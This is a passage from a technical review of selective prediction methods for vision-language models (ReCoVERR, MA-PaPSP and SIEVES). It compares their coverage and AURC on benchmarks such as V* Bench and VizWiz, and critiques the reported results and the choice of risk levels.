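HR-Bench-8k, like V\* Bench, contains questions about small details in large images. MME-RealWorld-Lite includes satellite images, traffic scenes and diagrams. The other two benchmarks are VizWiz and AdVQA. Mean coverage is the average of C@1%, C@5%, C@10% and so on up to C@30%.

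| Benchmark | Mean coverage, no search | Mean coverage, search | AURC, no search | AURC, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 42.9% | 54.5% | .157 | .154 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 34.0% | 28.6% | .209 | .245 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 11.8% | 0.3% | .353 | .416 |
| VizWiz | 1.2% | 0.3% | .479 | .548 |
| AdVQA | 3.4% | 0.4% | .361 | .364 |

The search improved the ranking only on V\* Bench, which has 191 questions. That result is also unstable, since coverage at 5% risk with the search was 0.0% in this test but 13.6% in a separate comparison that appears to use the same models. With three older models (InstructBLIP, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5), ReCoVERR covered 1.6%.

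These are weak results for ReCoVERR, but they come from researchers promoting a competing method. Their versions of ReCoVERR also used no object detections or captions from other models, which could have supplied more evidence. The results show that the search does not always transfer to new models and questions, but they don't show that it cannot work.

### Comparing the text with similar pictures

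Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model to check whether a VLM's text fits the image. CLIP and the similar SigLIP turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space, so the cosine similarity between an image and a caption can serve as a confidence score. The researchers call this approach plug-and-play selective prediction (PaPSP) because it needs no training and works with any VLM.

The plain score has two weaknesses. Pictures of the same thing can have quite different vectors, and a similarity of 0.3 may indicate a good match for one kind of picture but a poor one for another. A memory-augmented version, MA-PaPSP, addresses both.

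First, it finds the 15 examples most similar to the image in a collection of captioned pictures. It averages the vectors $u_i$ of their captions, weighted by their similarity $\gamma_i$ to the image:

$$\tilde u=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i u_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}.$$

The average estimates what a good caption's vector should look like. The method then replaces words in the VLM's caption to create false alternatives, such as "a woman on a bench" for "a woman on a sofa". If $w$ is the vector of the original caption and $w_k$ are those of the alternatives, the confidence score is

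$$s=\frac{e^{\cos(\tilde u,w)/T}}{e^{\cos(\tilde u,w)/T}+\sum_k e^{\cos(\tilde u,w_k)/T}},$$

where $T$ is a constant. Suppose $T=.1$ and one caption has a similarity of .80, while its alternatives have .75 and .60. Its score is .57. Another caption has a similarity of only .50, but its alternatives have .35 and .30, so it scores .74. The second caption ranks higher because it fits clearly better than its alternatives.

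With a large SigLIP model, this version lowered AURC from .136 to .109 on captions for MS-COCO photographs, and from .229 to .219 on Flickr30K, another photograph collection. It also beat a 72-billion-parameter VLM that Sarkar and colleagues asked to rate the captions (.115 and .227). Scoring a caption took 58 milliseconds when a small language model wrote the alternatives. A rule-based substitute cut this to 18 milliseconds and gave an AURC of .113 on MS-COCO.

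The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports two AURCs for the plain score on MS-COCO, .160 in an ablation and .136 in the main results, for what it describes as the same model. In the ablation, averaging retrieved captions alone lowered AURC to .143, adding alternatives alone lowered it to .156, and doing both lowered it to .109.

The paper also appears to print its error rule backwards. Its formula assigns an error of 1 when a caption's similarity to the human captions is at or above a cut-off $\beta$, which would count good captions as wrong. The rule should be

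$$\ell=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if similarity}<\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reported results fit the corrected rule. AURC fell when stronger VLMs wrote the captions, and Sarkar and colleagues attribute the drop to these captions being closer to the human ones. Under the printed rule, closer captions would have raised the risk.

The tests covered captions, matching images with texts, and classification, but not VQA. A system could turn a question and its answer into a statement such as "The banana is yellow" and score that. However, the method uses the image only to retrieve examples, then compares texts. Most pictures similar to the blue banana may show yellow ones, so their captions would support the wrong answer. The method may therefore work best when an answer describes the main content of an ordinary picture, and worst when it depends on an unusual detail.

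Retrieval also needs suitable examples. On chest X-rays, AURC was .264 with the plain score and .252 with examples retrieved from a large general collection of captioned pictures, but .137 with examples from the X-ray dataset's own collection.

### Image crops as evidence

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image before they answer. SIEVES, Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, gives the resulting crops to a separate selector along with the question, the full image, the visible reasoning and the answer. The selector predicts whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the relevant object, and whether the answer agrees with the crops.

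Training requires a label for each prediction. The correctness label $y$ comes from string matching or, if there is no match, a language-model judge. For localisation, the method measures how much of the object lies inside a crop:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{area of the object inside the crop}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

If a question involves several objects, the method takes the best crop for each and averages their scores. The label $g_{\text{loc}}$ is 1 if the result is at least .75.

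Suppose someone asks for the colour of a mug that occupies 100 × 100 pixels, and a crop of 500 × 400 pixels contains 80% of it. The recall is .80, so the label is 1. The usual measure in object detection divides the overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, which gives only .04. That measure penalises the crop for including the mug's surroundings, but a crop with some context is still useful for answering the question.

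The coherence label $g_{\text{coh}}$ comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which judges whether the final reasoning step and the answer agree with a crop. The label is always 0 if localisation failed. People agreed with the label in 92% of 200 checked cases.

The selector is a version of Gemma-3-4B with three outputs. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L=.6\,\mathrm{BCE}(c_{\text{corr}},y)+.3\,\mathrm{BCE}(c_{\text{loc}},g_{\text{loc}})+.1\,\mathrm{BCE}(c_{\text{coh}},g_{\text{coh}}),$$

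where BCE is the cross-entropy between a predicted probability and its 0-or-1 label. The confidence score uses the same weights:

$$c=.6\,c_{\text{corr}}+.3\,c_{\text{loc}}+.1\,c_{\text{coh}}.$$

An answer with predictions of .90, .20 and .20 scores .62, while one with .80, .80 and .70 scores .79. A selector that predicted only correctness, the first number in each set, would rank the first answer higher. SIEVES ranks the second higher because its crops seem to show the right part of the image.

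Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on Pixel-Reasoner's answers to questions about photographs and financial documents, then used it unchanged on answers from o3 and Gemini-3-Pro. An operator can do the same with a model whose terms of use forbid training on its outputs. The selector also remains usable after the answering model is updated, whereas an update can make a selector that reads hidden states unusable.

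### Results on five benchmarks

The fairest comparison is with a selector that has the same architecture and receives the same crops but learns only to predict correctness. The table shows coverage at the risk level that Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose for each benchmark.

| Benchmark and risk | Pixel-Reasoner, correctness only | Pixel-Reasoner, SIEVES | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini-3-Pro, correctness only | Gemini-3-Pro, SIEVES |
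|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench, 5% | 1.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz, 20% | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA, 10% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

SIEVES has higher coverage in all 15 comparisons, but the choice of risk levels favours it. For each benchmark, the table uses the lowest risk level at which any method reached 10% coverage, and on HR-Bench-8k, MME-RealWorld-Lite and VizWiz, only SIEVES reached it. SIEVES also had higher mean coverage in 14 of the 15 settings and lower AURC in 13, so its overall advantage doesn't depend on this choice, but the size of the advantage does. On HR-Bench-8k with Gemini-3-Pro, for example, SIEVES covers three times as much as the correctness-only selector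 at 1% risk but less at 5% risk (50.9% against 56.5%).

Strict risk limits still leave most questions unanswered. At 1% risk, SIEVES answered at most 14.4% of the questions in any benchmark, and at most 0.2% in VizWiz and AdVQA, the two with free-text answers. Those two are also hard for other reasons, so free text may not be the main cause of the low coverage. Even the 14.4% is uncertain, because it represents about 115 answers with at most one mistake, and certifying a 1% risk takes 473 answers when one is wrong.

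The localisation label provides most of the benefit for Pixel-Reasoner. Coverage averaged over the five benchmarks was 24.1% with correctness alone and 27.0% with localisation added. Adding coherence left coverage at 27.0% and lowered AURC only from .274 to .273. With o3, a selector trained only on coherence did better than one trained only on correctness (39.2% against 35.3%), but with Gemini-3-Pro it did worse (40.6% against 49.5%).

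A well-placed crop is an imperfect sign that an answer is right. At 5% risk on V\* Bench, SIEVES accepted 14.8% of o3's wrong answers with well-placed crops but only 11.7% of its right answers with poorly placed ones. Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly 80.5% of the time, but its crops met the localisation target in only 37% of cases. Penalising poor crops therefore discards many right answers from a model that can often answer without a crop that shows the object.

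### When a simpler score does as well

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also asked an untrained VLM to judge each answer. In one version, the VLM reasoned and then answered "yes" or "no", and the score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". In the other, it stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge is a separate model, so the first version works even when the answering model's token probabilities are unavailable.

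On V\* Bench with Gemini-3-Pro, the yes/no score covered 93.5% of answers at 5% risk, almost as much as SIEVES (95.0%). This is a poor test of selection because Gemini-3-Pro was right 94.3% of the time. Answering everything gave a risk of 5.7%, so a selector needed to remove only a few mistakes to meet the 5% limit.

The order of the methods also depends on whether the runs are pooled or averaged. The 95.0% comes from a pool of five sampled answers to each question. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach evaluated the five runs separately and averaged the results, the yes/no score covered 91.3%, SIEVES 84.4%, and the correctness-only selector 77.0%, compared with 40.7% for that selector in the pool. With only 191 questions, how highly a selector scores a few wrong answers can change its coverage by tens of points.

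For o3 on the same benchmark, the better method depends on the risk limit. At 5% risk, SIEVES covered 23.1% and the yes/no score covered 1.7%, but at 10% risk, SIEVES covered 69.3% and the yes/no score covered 84.2%. The yes/no score's coverage stayed at 84.2% at 15% and 20% risk, which suggests that it gave a large group of answers nearly identical scores, so the system has to accept or reject them together.

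The untrained scores usually failed on harder benchmarks. On VizWiz, both versions had zero coverage at every risk level up to 30% with all three answering models. These scores may rank answers usefully when the answering model is mostly right, but they don't reliably isolate a small set of safe answers when the model is often wrong.

### Why coverage on VizWiz is so low

Coverage on VizWiz depends partly on how responses were marked. People labelled 32% of its questions unanswerable, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach counted every response to those questions as wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is 68%. A model gets no credit for replying that the photograph is too blurred to read, although that may be the most useful reply.

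For the other questions, a response was marked correct only if it matched the most frequent of the ten human answers or a language-model judge considered it equivalent. A model could therefore be marked wrong for a different answer that several people had given. Accuracy was 38.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, 46.9% for o3 and 43.6% for Gemini-3-Pro. Among answerable questions alone, these figures correspond to 56%, 69% and 64%.

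Strict marking explains only part of the result. Under the same rules, a perfect ranking of o3's answers would cover 59% of the questions at 20% risk, compared with 11.7% for SIEVES. The selector was trained only on answerable questions, so it had no direct way to learn to recognise unanswerable ones. The localisation score could help when an object is missing from the picture, but a crop can show the right object and still be too blurred to read.

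The same language model also marked the answers for training and testing on VizWiz and AdVQA. Santilli and colleagues warned that such shared errors can inflate a selector's measured performance. Any inflation should be similar for SIEVES and the correctness-only selector, but it could give both an advantage over the untrained scores.

### Carrying a threshold to new questions

The coverage figures apply only if the operator can find the best threshold for each benchmark. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also ran a stricter test, with new questions and a new answering model. They set the threshold on 3,695 of Pixel-Reasoner's answers to held-out photograph questions and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on the five benchmarks.

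The table shows Effective Reliability in points per hundred questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correctness-only selector | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.60 | 20.17 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 12.22 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| 10 | −0.78 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −0.19 | −4.02 |

SIEVES did better at moderate penalties, and at a penalty of 2 it did better on all five benchmarks. At a penalty of 100, both methods scored below 0, which is the score of a system that never answers. At that penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, but 13% of the VizWiz answers that SIEVES accepted were wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that these results do not establish that SIEVES controls risk on unfamiliar data. SIEVES can rank answers from a new model, but an operator with strict requirements still needs marked examples of that model's answers to the new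 questions to set the threshold.

### One answer with a selector, or five answers?

An operator could instead sample five answers and use the share that agree as the confidence score. This is simpler than SIEVES, but it requires five calls to the expensive model. The table compares average coverage at the same risk levels as before. For each benchmark, it includes only the answering models that had five samples. It covers all three models on V\* Bench, only Pixel-Reasoner and o3 on the next two benchmarks, and only Pixel-Reasoner on VizWiz.

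| Method | Cost per 100 questions | V\* Bench, 5% | HR-Bench-8k, 1% | MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | VizWiz, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, SIEVES | $1.85 | 42.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Five answers, agreement | $9.83 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Five answers, weighted by correctness-only selector | $9.86 | 65.8% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Five answers, weighted by SIEVES | $9.86 | 69.2% | 17.8% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

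The cost estimates leave out hidden reasoning tokens, so the real bill for o3 and Gemini-3-Pro would be higher. The selector costs less than one cent per hundred questions. Sampling takes an estimated 29 seconds when the five calls run in parallel, compared with 17 seconds for one answer and its SIEVES score.

With o3, plain agreement reached 81.3% coverage at 5% risk on V\* Bench, compared with 23.1% for SIEVES. Its mean coverage on HR-Bench-8k was also higher (78.1% compared with 67.7%), but it covered nothing at 1% risk because, like semantic entropy, it can't rank unanimous answers against each other.

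Selector scores can break these ties. For each distinct answer $a$, the weighted method adds the scores $c_i$ of the samples that gave it:

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}c_i.$$

The system returns the answer with the largest sum and uses that sum as its confidence. If all five samples are "blue" and their average selector score is .8, the confidence is .8. If all five are "yellow" and their average score is .5, the confidence is .5, although agreement alone would give both answers a confidence of 1.

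Most of the improvement over plain agreement comes from using any trained selector. On HR-Bench-8k, the correctness-only selector raised coverage from 0.0% to 11.6%, and SIEVES added another 6.2 points. Weighting can reduce coverage when agreement is already reliable. For o3 on V\* Bench, taking the majority answer with plain agreement covered 91.1% of questions at 5% risk, while weighting by SIEVES covered 85.8%.
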